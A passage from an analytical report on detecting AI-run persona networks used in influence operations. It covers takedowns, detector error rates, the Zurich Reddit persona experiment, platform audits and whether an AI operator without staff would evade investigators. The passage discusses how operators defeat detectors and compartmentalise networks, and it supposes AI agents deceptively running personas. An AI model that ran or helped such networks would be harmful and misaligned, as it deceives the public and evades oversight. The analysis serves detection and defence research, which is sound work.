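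The operation had also begun making videos with other companies' tools. ChatGPT wrote a script in Russian, the operators cut it into two-sentence pieces, and ChatGPT then wrote a video prompt for each. Another model apparently made the footage. In one video, a French caption contained a mistake that wasn't in ChatGPT's translation, which suggests someone transcribed the caption from the audio without checking it. Some videos featured an AI-generated newsreader and appeared on YouTube and TikTok channels that didn't carry the Stop News name.

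The returning operation had a small audience. Its main X account for Africa had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts got more than four retweets. The 50 videos on the newsreader's YouTube channel averaged about 5,100 views, but OpenAI saw no evidence that people were sharing them.

The takedown may not explain this, because Stop News may never have had a large audience. OpenAI had placed it in Category Three on the Breakout Scale, mainly because several British websites appeared to be its partners. VIGINUM and other researchers later found that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add material without the site owners' knowledge. OpenAI then lowered the rating to Category Two.

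Operators who return after a takedown can keep a familiar name to win back followers, but this also makes them easier for investigators to find than if they started again under a new name with no audience. The need to start again may explain why No Bell's newest Facebook pages had so few followers, since investigators found references to earlier pages about Zambia and Namibia that had already been taken down. But Meta could not remove the operation's articles from news websites.

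Stop News also produced adverts for Russian companies, including unlicensed online gambling, which fits a marketing business that runs influence operations for clients. Losing accounts costs such a business money, but it can create more as long as clients pay, so it has a reason to risk returning. STORM-2035, the Iranian operation that OpenAI disrupted in 2024, had also returned by June 2025, when OpenAI listed it under "Recidivist Influence Activity".

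Nobody knows how many operators give up after a takedown. Investigators most easily recognise those who return with the same websites, hashtags or habits. If an operator changes everything, investigators may count that operator as having stopped, or count the later activity as a new operation if they find it. The published cases also include no comparison with similar operations that companies left alone.

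Quick removals can make these questions harder to answer. When platforms removed the accounts attacking Takaichi, they kept the posts from reaching more people but may also have removed evidence that outside investigators needed. OpenAI found only a handful of uses of the campaign's hashtags and said platforms might already have deleted others. The platforms may still have records, but unless they share them, outsiders who find the operator's next network will have fewer old posts to compare it with.

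## How many networks are missed, and how many genuine users are flagged?

Calculating what share of persona networks escape detection would require counting the networks that nobody has found. Researchers usually test detectors on networks that platforms have already caught. Di Marco and colleagues, for example, studied accounts that Twitter had removed for taking part in state-backed operations, along with a control group of users who had posted about similar topics at the same time.

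This selection bias can distort a detector's score in either direction. If Twitter mostly caught clumsy operations, a detector that finds 90% of their accounts might find far fewer accounts from careful ones. But the control group may contain personas from networks that Twitter missed, and the test would count a detector's correct flags on those personas as errors.

People can't reliably supply the missing labels either. *BotSim* (Qiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which human judges labelled social spam bots with less than 24% accuracy.

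A standard way to estimate the size of an unseen population is to compare two independent searches. If one company finds 40 networks, another finds 30, and 12 are on both lists, then the first company found 40% of the second company's networks. If it found the same share of all networks, there are about 100 in total. But companies share leads, and obvious networks are likely to be on both lists. Both increase the overlap, so the estimate would be too low.

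### Do most networks really reach so few people?

Most of the operations that companies have exposed had small audiences, but that may partly reflect which operations get exposed. Suppose there are 100 networks, and 80 of them are careless and never find an audience. The other 20 are careful, and ten of those reach a large audience. If investigators catch 60% of the careless networks and 10% of the careful ones, they will expose 50 networks, one of which had a large audience. Someone relying on the published cases would then estimate that 2% of networks reach a large audience, when the true figure is 10%.

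The bias could also run in the opposite direction, because a large audience includes more people who might notice something odd. If investigators caught all ten successful networks and caught the rest at the same rates as before, about 17% of the exposed networks would have had a large audience. Fast removals can also keep a network's audience small, so a small audience doesn't prove that the network was harmless.

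Some exposed networks had large audiences. StratCom Moldova's *Public Awareness Report on Information Manipulation* (2026) describes 259 inauthentic TikTok accounts with over 532,000 followers. Between 1 January and 14 April 2026, they published 14,370 posts that received about 115.6 million views, or roughly 8,000 per post. Some of those views may have been bought, and one person can account for many views.

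Averages can also hide the few accounts that matter most. VPNCentral's *Russian and Chinese Influence Networks Use AI to Look More Human Online* reports that the typical inauthentic account in Two Six Technologies' data got one engagement, such as a like or reply, for every 3 to 50 posts. But each year an average of 15 pro-Russian accounts had tens of thousands of followers and got 17 to 22 engagements per post, at least 50 times the typical rate. These accounts also wrote much of the material that the others could amplify. Two Six Technologies explains in *More sophistication, less slop* that it used machine-learning models to identify accounts with high confidence. The most convincing accounts may therefore be missing from its data.

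Di Marco and colleagues estimated influence by simulating how a message would spread through repost networks if it started from an operation's real accounts, and how it would spread from the same number of well-connected accounts. Several state-backed operations matched or beat the well-connected accounts. By contrast, the coordinated accounts in the 2019 UK election data had little influence on how posts spread. The simulation assumed that every user was equally likely to pass a message on, so it measures how well placed the accounts were to spread a message, not how many people they persuaded.

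### Precision, recall and the base rate

Even a detector with excellent test scores may be wrong about most of the people it flags. Recall is the share of accounts in covert networks that the detector flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. The base rate is the share of all accounts that belong to covert networks, and precision depends heavily on it:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate))

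The false-positive rate is the share of genuine accounts that the detector wrongly flags. Consider a platform with a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to covert networks, and a detector with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate. Researchers often test such a detector on equal numbers of covert and genuine accounts, which gives a very different impression:

| | Balanced test | Whole platform |
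|---|---|---|
| Accounts in covert networks | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Genuine accounts | 1,000 | 999,000 |
| Covert accounts flagged | 950 | 950 |
| Genuine accounts flagged | 10 | 9,990 |
| Precision | 99% | 9% |

The detector is equally good in both columns, but genuine users on the platform are so numerous that 1% of them far outnumber the personas. For at least half of its flags to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 1,050 genuine accounts.

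Accuracy, the share of all accounts that a detector classifies correctly, is even less informative. A detector that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate on this platform.

A high AUC can also be misleading, because a small percentage of genuine accounts can still be a large number. In *TeleTwin*, the detector that compares the meaning of posts had an AUC of 0.94 against a reworded campaign that posted its message once a day. This means that a random genuine channel looked more suspicious than a random campaign channel 6% of the time. About 12 of the 195 genuine channels therefore ranked above a typical campaign channel, which is why the ten most suspicious channels included only one from the campaign on average. At the same AUC, about 60,000 of the million accounts on the imaginary platform would rank above a typical persona.

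### Planting a campaign with known members

Researchers can avoid the missing-label problem by creating the covert network themselves. *TeleTwin* added invented campaigns first to real Telegram posts and then to a simulation of Telegram.

In the tests on real posts, each of the older detection methods failed once the operator changed one habit. A detector that looked for channels posting in the same two-minute periods had an AUC of 0.95 to 0.97 when the campaign channels posted within five minutes of one another, but did no better than guessing when they spread their posts over six hours. A search for shared links worked perfectly until the campaign stopped using links.

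To compare false alarms, the researchers set each detector to catch 80% of the campaign channels. The detector based on meaning then flagged at most 0.3% of genuine channels when the campaign posted its message four times a day. For the hardest campaign, in which each channel restated a vague rumour once a day in its own voice, it flagged 16.6% of genuine channels. With ten campaign channels among about 195 genuine ones, that means flagging roughly eight campaign channels and 32 genuine ones.

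The detector also wrongly flagged some communities more than others. Against the hardest campaign, it flagged 29% of the channels that compile public reports about the war and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. By contrast, a detector based on shared phrases flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels during the Iran–Israel war of June 2025, although that figure is very rough because the data included only eight such channels. The choice of detector can therefore determine which community attracts suspicion. Channels that repeat the same news agencies or official statements are especially likely to be wrongly flagged.

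The simulation was meant to be a more realistic test, in which ordinary channels could react to the campaign. It ran hour by hour and combined real posts from 20 official and state-media channels with posts from 100 channels simulated by Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model. The researchers gave the model a description of each channel, eight of its posts, and its posting habits from March to May 2025. They then simulated June to August and compared the results with the real channels' posts.

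The simulated channels reacted to the June war without being told to, and their daily attention to the conflict followed that of the real channels fairly closely (a correlation of 0.86, compared with 0.64 for the best simple statistical model). But on the first day of the war, their posts about the conflict slightly more than doubled, while the real channels' posts about it rose to more than ten times the usual number.

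Every detector failed in this setting, where the simulated channels all sounded alike. To catch 80% of the campaign channels, the detector based on meaning also flagged 62 to 72 of the 120 ordinary ones. Researchers know exactly which accounts in a simulation are covert, but the simulated ordinary accounts may not resemble real ones. The tests on real posts are therefore the better guide to present-day detection.

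### Old detectors and new bots

In *BotSim*, Qiao and colleagues retrained 11 detection methods on each of six datasets, so the results show how well the same methods worked when they had examples of bots driven by language models to learn from. *TeleTwin* cites the paper as evidence for a slightly different claim, that detectors trained on older bots lose accuracy on these newer ones.

The new dataset combined 1,907 human accounts from six news communities on Reddit with 1,000 simulated bots that used GPT-4o mini. The bots' goal was to spread disinformation about the war in Ukraine, the Israeli–Palestinian conflict and US politics while also discussing other news as cover. The researchers gave them posting statistics like those of real users and let the model choose which posts to answer. The accuracy of three of the methods shows how much the results varied:

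| Method | Twitter bots, 2015 dataset | Twitter bots, 2020 dataset | AI-driven bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest, using account statistics | 97.0% | 85.0% | 75.7% |
| Neural network, using the text of posts | 96.2% | 71.3% | 50.8% |
| BotRGCN, which also uses links between accounts | 98.5% | 86.8% | 89.9% |

The text method did worse than calling every account human, which would have been right about 66% of the time. BotRGCN did better on the AI-driven bots than on the 2020 dataset, but a flaw in the simulation helped it. The researchers had collected the human posts beforehand, so bots could reply to humans but humans never replied to bots. A detector could learn to look for the missing human replies instead of learning how bots behave. When the researchers reversed some of the links to imitate replies from humans, performance initially fell.

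Yang and Menczer tested Botometer, a bot detector that considers more than 1,000 features of a Twitter account, on the newer fox8 botnet. Botometer, whose training predated ChatGPT's release, scored most of the fox8 accounts as human-like.

Newer detectors can learn from these datasets. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) reports the best results among the detectors it tested on fox8 and the *BotSim* accounts. But a detector that does well on held-out accounts from a familiar network may still miss a new network. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (Xiong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 215 papers, found some studies reporting detection accuracy above 98% and others in which up to 29.6% of AI-enhanced bots evaded detection.

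Part of the problem is how researchers divide their data. They often assign accounts at random to a training set and a test set, so accounts from one campaign appear in both. A detector can then score well by learning that campaign's favourite hashtag or working hours. These patterns may not help much against another operator, since Ariyarathne and colleagues found that campaigns differ. A harder test would be to train the detector on campaigns exposed before a certain date and test it only on later ones. That is closer to a platform's task, because operators change their methods and genuine users change too, for instance by starting to write with AI.

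The human accounts also need to come from the same period as the bots. In the fox8 data, they came from four datasets dating from 2017 to 2019, several years before researchers discovered the botnet. A detector might therefore succeed partly by telling older accounts from newer ones.

Testing a detector on a second platform would show whether it relies on features that only the first platform has. On X, investigators can compare whom accounts follow and what they repost. Telegram channels broadcast to subscribers and forward one another's messages, so a detector trained on X would have to use different evidence there.

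### The University of Zurich's personas on Reddit

Researchers can also plant personas on a real platform and see how many it removes. A University of Zurich team planted AI personas on r/changemyview, a Reddit community where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The team wanted to measure how persuasive AI was, but the experiment also tested Reddit's defences.

*Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the team behind the experiment tried to launch 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, so they could still read the forum but nobody else there could see their posts. The other 13 kept posting, which means Reddit stopped 62% of the accounts by itself and missed 38%.

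Those 13 became known only because the researchers told the forum's moderators about them. The moderators' April 2025 announcement, reprinted in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), says the team had sent them a message and lists of the active and removed accounts the month before. After the announcement, Reddit banned every account linked to the experiment. A company statement quoted in Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* said Reddit had detected "many" of the accounts, which is consistent with the team's figures.

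The surviving accounts posted very little. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports 1,783 comments over roughly four months, or about 15 a day in a forum that received about 7,000 posts daily. Each account averaged little more than one comment a day. The accounts only had to answer strangers, so they didn't need to share links or promote one another. The AI claimed various identities in its comments, including a male survivor of statutory rape and a trauma counsellor. A second model guessed the age, gender, location and politics of the person being answered so that the AI could tailor its argument to them.

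Reddit banned 21 of the experiment's 34 accounts, but the network kept operating, so a test that counts accounts would give a different result from one that counts networks. Reddit could have removed all the accounts if it had linked the 21 to the other 13. It isn't clear whether Reddit looked for such links, or why it banned the 21. They may have looked automated, or Reddit may have banned them for an unrelated reason, such as rules aimed at new accounts.

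The experiment also did not measure how many genuine users Reddit wrongly banned over the same period. That number matters because a platform that blocked every new account would have caught all 34, but it would have blocked genuine users too. The 38% figure is not a reliable estimate of how many AI personas Reddit misses elsewhere, because one operator ran all the accounts in one forum. The researchers also read every comment before posting it, so they could have caught mistakes that would have exposed a fully automated network.

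Researchers are unlikely to run many more tests like this one. The forum's members had not agreed to take part, Reddit threatened legal action, and the team decided not to publish its results. The university's ethics committee said it would apply stricter reviews in future and coordinate with online communities before such studies.

### Testing platforms with bots and bought engagement

Other audits have used simpler bots. *Social Media Bot Policies* (2024), a University of Notre Dame study, examined the rules and technical defences of eight platforms: X, Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok, Mastodon, Reddit and LinkedIn. The researchers used GPT-4 and Selenium, a tool that controls a web browser, to test whether an automated account could operate on them. The bots were able to log in automatically. But the study tested only whether a platform would admit individual bots, not whether it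 could recognise a hundred bots as one network.

NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a research centre in Riga, runs larger tests by buying fake engagement and tracking what happens to it. The researchers can identify accounts as inauthentic because they deliver the purchased likes and comments, which gives the researchers a list to check later. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, by Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, describes the most recent audit, which ran from September to November 2025.

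The centre paid about €252 for more than 100,000 units of engagement from over 30,000 accounts on seven platforms, according to PPC Land's *Cheap bots overwhelm platforms despite years of detection promises*. Four weeks later, most of the platforms had left most of the accounts and engagement in place. The Russian social network VKontakte removed the largest share, 96% of the accounts the researchers had identified.

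The centre's first test, in 2019, had a similar result. NATO StratCom COE's *How social media companies are failing to combat inauthentic behaviour online* says the centre spent €300 on 54,380 comments, likes, views and followers, and four-fifths were still online after four weeks. The researchers reported a sample of the accounts to the platforms, and more than 95% were still active three weeks later. The price per thousand units has since fallen from about €5.50 to €2.50 or less, although the two purchases may have contained different mixes of cheap and expensive engagement.

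These results make it hard to argue that platforms remove most fake accounts. They are weaker evidence about persona networks, because accounts that sell likes don't need a convincing history or consistent opinions. Such accounts are probably easier to detect than careful personas, but platforms may also consider them less urgent. Like the Reddit experiment, the audits measure only recall. VKontakte's 96% would be less impressive if the company had also removed many genuine users, and buying engagement can't show whether it did.

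### When real people act together

Activists and fans are probably the main source of false accusations, because they coordinate for much the same purposes as covert networks, but openly. If a charity emails 5,000 supporters a suggested post and a link and asks them to publish both at six o'clock, those who do will match on wording, links and timing, even though nobody is hiding the common source. Di Marco and colleagues note that memes and viral trends can also draw many users to the same material without any plan.

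Detectors may also flag real people whom an influence operation has persuaded, because its most enthusiastic supporters may look like its personas. In some of *TeleTwin*'s simulations, ordinary channels could see the campaign's posts, and some began to repeat its claims in their own words. In one pair of runs, 15 ordinary channels did so each time, and the detector wrongly flagged 11 of them. In each run, it wrongly flagged 64 to 66 ordinary channels in total.

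Investigators often can't distinguish these groups from a covert network by their public behaviour. The most direct safeguard is to require evidence of deception, such as a stolen photograph or one person logging in to thirty accounts, before accusing anyone. This would protect the charity's supporters, but outside researchers seldom have such evidence, so following the rule strictly would force them to leave many real networks unnamed.

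*TeleTwin* recommends human review, which can greatly improve precision. Suppose that reviewers on the imaginary platform with a million accounts confirm 90% of the flagged personas and clear 95% of the flagged genuine users. They would identify 855 personas but mistake about 500 genuine users for personas, raising precision from 9% to 63%. Recall would fall from 95% to about 86%. At ten minutes per account, the work would take around 1,800 hours. The assumed error rates are optimistic if reviewers see only public posts, because the human judges did badly with spam bots.

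A platform can avoid some of this work by raising the similarity threshold for a flag, but it will then miss quieter networks. *TeleTwin* also recommends checking error rates separately for each community, because an overall false-positive rate of 1% seems less tolerable if most of the errors fall on one side of a war. However, this check requires the platform to sort its users by political outlook, which many of them would reasonably object to.

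Appeals can correct some errors, but only if users know that the platform has acted against them. Shadow bans are useful against persona networks because they give operators less warning than open bans. However, a genuine user who is shadow banned may conclude that nobody is interested in their posts, and so not appeal. The number of successful appeals is therefore a poor measure of how many people a platform has wrongly flagged. Telling users exactly what made them look suspicious would make appeals fairer, but it would also help operators avoid detection.

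Some communities restrict a subject instead of trying to identify every covert account. Jacobs's *Spammers are flooding Reddit with fake posts* describes how companies selling peptides and hormone treatments planted discussions in Reddit's biohackers community, hoping that AI search tools would repeat their claims. They used accounts with ordinary-looking histories and sometimes paid real people to take part. The moderators banned new standalone posts about these treatments and moved the subject to weekly threads. This avoids accusing any particular user, but people with honest questions now have to wait for the weekly thread or join a crowded one. One moderator called the risk of over-moderation "very real".

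## Would a network without human staff be harder to expose?

Every persona network that investigators have attributed so far had people or an organisation behind it. According to The Indian Express, investigators traced the 2026 campaigns in which AI agents ran the accounts to two governments and two private companies. Nobody has publicly documented a network that an AI set up for its own purposes, so any conclusion about one is extrapolated from operations that people ran.

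### Fewer people, fewer leaks

Staff are a weak point in any secret operation because they resign, fall out with their managers, talk to friends and make mistakes. According to *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, the philosopher Charles Pigden calls a conspiracy "defectible" if its members have little to lose and much to gain by revealing it. A software persona has nothing to gain by revealing the network it belongs to.

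Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how quickly secrets come out. Suppose that N people know a secret, and that each has a probability p of giving it away in any year, whether deliberately or by accident. The chance that the secret is out after t years is

L = 1 − e^(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))

Here 1 − (1 − p)^N is the chance that at least one person leaks within a year, and Grimes treats it as the expected number of leaks per year.

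He estimated p from three secrets that insiders had revealed: the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, the Tuskegee study (in which American health officials left Black men's syphilis untreated), and the FBI's use of unreliable forensic evidence. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time the secret came out, then solved for p. He also used high headcounts, such as all 30,000 NSA staff, which lowered his estimates of p. PRISM and Tuskegee each gave about 4 leaks a year per million people, and the FBI case gave 245.

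At Grimes's lowest leak rate, about 2,500 people could keep a secret for five years with a 5% risk of exposure, or about 1,250 people for ten years. Grimes concluded that keeping a secret for a long time probably depends more on limiting how many people know it than on finding unusually discreet people. AI could make that number very small. The ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement described 300 operators in one province. Over ten years, Grimes's formula gives a group of that size a 1.2% chance of exposure at his lowest leak rate and a 51% chance at his highest. If one person ran the same accounts with software, the chance would be under 0.3% even at the highest rate.

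An estimate that can be either 1.2% or 51% isn't much use, and critics doubt the figures behind it. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, objects that Grimes studied only secrets that came out, since nobody can count the ones that didn't. The three cases also have little in common. The Tuskegee researchers even published their results in medical journals. Hagen adds that the size of a whole institution is a poor guide to how many of its staff could have revealed a particular secret. Studying only exposed secrets overstates the leak rate, while counting staff who knew nothing understates it.

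Hagen also cites the philosopher M Dentith, who points out that the whistleblowers in these cases were employees who discovered what their colleagues were doing, not conspirators themselves. This may be another reason to expect fewer leaks from an AI-run network, which has no colleagues nearby to become suspicious.

The original equations also had a flaw. When the number of conspirators shrank over time, the calculated chance that the secret had already come out could fall, even though exposure can't be undone. A reader, nmrqip (2016), pointed this out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, and Grimes corrected the equations in *Correction* (2016). The results for a constant number of conspirators didn't change.

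Those results are also limited because the formula caps the expected number of leaks at one a year, however many people know the secret. With 2.1 million conspirators, the chance of exposure would take about three years to reach 95%. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) uses the same kind of calculation and almost the same leak rate per person, but it calculates by the week instead of by the year and gives about 20 weeks for a group of that size. The choice of interval makes little difference for a staff of 300.

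For persona networks, it matters more that Grimes left out discovery by outsiders, since platforms, AI providers and researchers found most of the known networks. Software can also expose the network it runs, as happened when the fox8 bots posted ChatGPT's refusals.

### One link can expose the rest

The main reason to expect the opposite is that a single controller gives all its personas something in common, so one discovered link can lead investigators to many accounts. Suppose that each of n accounts independently has a 1% chance of revealing the source in a given year. (The 1% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the real rate.) The chance that the source stays hidden for the year is

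0.99ⁿ

If each account independently has a 1% chance of being exposed, the chance that none is exposed is 37% for 100 accounts and about 0.004% for 1,000. Each persona an operator adds with AI therefore raises the risk of exposure, even if no human knows the secret.

But accounts that one program runs are unlikely to fail independently. An employee who forgets to turn on a VPN endangers the few accounts they manage, whereas a bug in the program could affect every account at once. The table below keeps each account's yearly risk at about 1% but varies how much of that risk comes from faults that all the accounts share:

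| Source of the risk | 100 accounts stay hidden | 1,000 accounts stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate faults | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half separate, half shared | 60% | 0.7% |
| Entirely shared faults | 99% | 99% |

When one program runs every persona, the accounts share the same faults, so a year without any failure is more likely than if hundreds of accounts could each fail separately. A well-tested program might therefore keep a large network hidden for longer than a large staff could, but if it failed, it would expose every persona at once.

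The table understates the risk of exposure for large networks because it assumes that adding accounts doesn't make each one easier to spot. A larger network of similar accounts is easier to detect under the detection formula from Iannucci and colleagues.

An operator can limit the damage by dividing the network into compartments that share nothing visible. Suppose a network has 1,000 accounts in 20 compartments of 50, each account has an independent 1% chance of being discovered during the year, and a discovery exposes only that account's compartment. Each compartment then has a 39.5% chance of being exposed during the year. On average, investigators would find about eight compartments, and about 605 accounts would remain.

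The controller's chance of staying hidden depends on how often an exposed compartment leads back to it. If every exposed compartment does, the controller has a 0.004% chance of staying hidden for the year, the same as before. If one in ten does, the chance is 45%, and if one in a hundred does, it is 92%. That 92% falls to 67% over five years if the operator keeps replacing the lost accounts.

The model can support almost any answer until someone measures how often one discovery leads to the controller. That rate probably varies between observers. Reddit banned most of the University of Zurich's accounts without finding the rest, whereas Anthropic could see that the 2025 orchestrator's sub-operations were connected.

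### What gave the known networks away

Published cases give some evidence of which links investigators follow. Companies rarely disclose what first made them suspicious, so the table sorts cases by evidence that helped expose the operator or connect the accounts. Several cases could fit more than one row.

| What helped expose the network | Examples | Would an AI operator still produce it? |
|---|---|---|
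| Office work, such as status reports and instructions to staff | China's "cyber special operations", Dark Clark, Sneer Review, Trolling Stone | Less of it, though it would still need plans and records |
| Shared infrastructure or tools | The French agency's news sites, the 29 Claude accounts in Bangladesh | Yes, unless it kept everything separate |
| The accounts' behaviour | fox8, Tech and Tariffs, the Israeli "Mother-Child" network | Yes, if the personas had to work together |
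| A tip or published report from another company | No Bell, Uncle Spam, STORM-2035 | Yes, if another company noticed something |
| The operator's own disclosure | The remaining accounts in the Reddit experiment | Only if it decided to disclose them |

If AI replaced a network's human staff, the biggest loss for investigators would be the requests unrelated to propaganda that reveal who the operators are. A human employee may use the same ChatGPT account for propaganda and the rest of their work. In February 2026, OpenAI described a scam network in Cambodia in which some users asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". Others had ChatGPT translate messages between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. OpenAI also reported that in Tech and Tariffs, the users who wrote posts about US trade policy asked for risk assessments of school-bullying incidents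 and crowd movements in Shanghai, which helped connect them to China's public security system.

A network without human staff would still need to store what each persona had said and the network's goals. A provider that can read memory files, like those Anthropic found in the case linked to the MEK, the exiled Iranian opposition group, can learn as much from them as from a status report. The files may also be easier to search for, because software tends to load the same text repeatedly, while staff describe their work differently each time.

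Clues about nationality and working hours would also become less useful, because an AI has no native language to conceal and doesn't need breaks. It might instead leave patterns that people don't, such as identical browser settings, unless its designer varied them.

The accounts' behaviour is probably the evidence most likely to remain. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, campaign agents that knew only their goal still promoted one another heavily. When they also knew who their teammates were, they returned one another's attention more often and wrote one another more positive comments. An AI operator could forbid mutual promotion, but the personas would then lose one of their main ways of attracting attention. The accounts that survived in the Reddit experiment did not promote one another.

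Tips are different because they depend on someone else noticing the network first. Meta gave OpenAI the lead on No Bell, but OpenAI didn't say how Meta had found the network. If Meta noticed fake news pages, it could have done so whether a person or an AI was running them.

Like Grimes's estimate, this sorting includes only networks that somebody found, so it may overstate how much investigators depend on human carelessness.

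### What an AI operator would still depend on

An AI that worked through a provider's service would be the most exposed. As with the 2025 orchestrator, the provider would see the plans for every persona and could stop the whole network by closing one customer account. Using many accounts would help only if their requests looked unrelated. The AI would also have to pay for anything beyond free use, so a bank or card company might have a record of whose money it spent. Platforms and upstream services, such as email and internet companies, would see the same activity they see now.

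If the AI ran on privately held weights, no AI provider would see its activity. The hardware might not stand out either. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which small open-weight models on ordinary computers made it faster and cheaper to write short political posts for personas, though nobody has tested this in a real coordinated campaign. Still, somebody has to own or rent the computers. If a person let the AI use them, investigators could look for that person. If the AI had taken over a stranger's machines, the owner or a cloud company might notice the extra load.

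Platforms would still see the accounts' registrations, logins and behaviour, and outside researchers would see their posts. These observers could link the accounts but might not be able to identify who was behind them. US officials haven't explained how investigators traced the Chinese and Iranian agent campaigns. If they relied on informants or on messages between staff, those methods wouldn't work on a network without staff, and investigators might trace it only as far as a rented server and a false name.

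An AI could also recruit people, and some kinds of work would require it to. According to OpenAI's February 2026 report, the main ChatGPT user linked to Rybar, the Russian network behind Fish Food, asked the model to edit a proposal for an election interference team, apparently in Africa. The team would have recruited local agents and organised large events. The user's most ambitious project had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. OpenAI found no sign that any of these plans had gone ahead, but whoever carried them out would have needed people on the ground and a way to pay them.

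Recruits would bring back the risk of leaks, though perhaps not in proportion to their number. Grimes counts only people who know enough to reveal the secret, and the researchers who worked for Dark Clark's fake think tank apparently didn't know that Russians employed them. KJZZ reports that OpenAI compared the think tank to an earlier Russian operation, which posed as an independent news outlet in 2020. But even unwitting recruits have messages and payment records, and an investigator who found a recruit could ask who had hired them, which isn't possible with a software persona.

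Editors can have similar evidence in their emails with the personas. The Middle East Monitor, a British news site, published at least 21 articles by four of the journalists invented for Bogus Bylines, and told NPR that it was reviewing its submissions process. An AI could probably correspond with an editor as well as the Iranian operators did, but the editor would still have the emails.

A network may also combine these arrangements. In the Cambodian scam, an AI chatbot played a flirtatious receptionist and sent men to Telegram, where people using ChatGPT joined the conversations and pressed the men for money. An operator could automate the less important contacts and assign people to the most important ones. Both the AI provider and the victims would then have records of the operation.

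### The warning about AI swarms

The best-known warning about this kind of network is *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in 2026. It defines a malicious AI swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have persistent identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time, need minimal human oversight and can work across platforms.

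The paper's main concern is false consensus. People treat widespread agreement as evidence, and a crowd's combined judgement can beat an expert's, but only if its members judge independently. A swarm could make one operator's opinion look like the shared view of several communities that normally disagree. It could also harass a journalist or politician with thousands of personas that adapt to the victim's replies, or fill the web with text that later AI models learn from. The paper says a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda already appears to be trying to influence AI models this way, because it copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit.

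Schroeder and colleagues expect swarms to be harder to detect for two main reasons. Agents that vary their language and posting times can avoid detectors that look for synchronised accounts. And if agents adapt locally and only occasionally synchronise with a central node, investigators will have fewer commands to trace.

Some of the abilities they describe would also create evidence. They suggest that a swarm could run millions of small experiments and spread the most successful messages among its agents, but this would make the personas more alike. A swarm that stays in a community for years gives investigators years of behaviour to compare. In the simple model with separate 1% risks, the chance that 100 accounts stay hidden falls from 37% over one year to 0.7% over five. A swarm without direct commands would still have a shared objective, which was enough to produce visible coordination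 in the simulation by Orlando and colleagues.

The paper calls its predictions conditional. It acknowledges that Russia's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users accounted for 70% of the exposure. The paper argues that AI could remove the cost and speed limits of human staff, but a cheaper campaign could still fail to persuade anyone.

There have been few direct replies. A blog post, *When "Agentic" Goes Rogue* (2026), accepts most of the diagnosis but denies that the dangers follow inevitably from agentic AI, and argues that coordination matters more than autonomy. That distinction helps with detection because a platform can look for coordination without first establishing whether a human approved each post.

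However, *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, the October 2026 follow-up by the same lead author, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are conducting influence operations at scale. It expects people and AI to run campaigns together first. People can supply local knowledge, credibility and access to platforms, while AI supplies volume, translation and consistent personas. The paper therefore recommends studying the whole network of people and machines instead of the agents alone.

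### Proposed defences

The *Science* paper says that no defence is likely to stop every swarm, and proposes measures meant to make swarms more expensive to run and more likely to be discovered. The first is for platforms to search continuously for statistically unusual coordination, with public audits of how well they do it. The paper acknowledges that attackers could train swarms to imitate genuine grassroots campaigns, and that governments could abuse badly designed rules. It also recommends that researchers test detectors on simulated swarms, though these simulations could have the same drawbacks as *TeleTwin*.

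Another proposal would require companies to disclose promptly when they flag an account for apparent coordination. This would make appeals easier, but an AI operator that runs constant experiments might learn from the notices faster than a human team could.

Stronger proof of identity would make it harder to create personas in bulk. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously, because dissidents and whistleblowers may need to hide their names. They note that millions of people have no identity documents and that attackers can hijack verified accounts. Proof that an account belongs to a human also wouldn't stop human recruits like Dark Clark's researchers.

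The paper also proposes a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would share evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. This could be especially useful against an operator that divides its work among several services.

Their most practical suggestion may be to attack the market for fake accounts and engagement. They would deny advertising revenue to content spread by swarms and discount fake engagement when ranking posts or sharing revenue. Raising the price of accounts would affect an AI operator as much as a human one. IntelEye's agents, for example, ran on bought accounts, most of which didn't work, according to the company's co-founder. An AI without staff would face the same suppliers and failure rate, unless it could open accounts more reliably itself.
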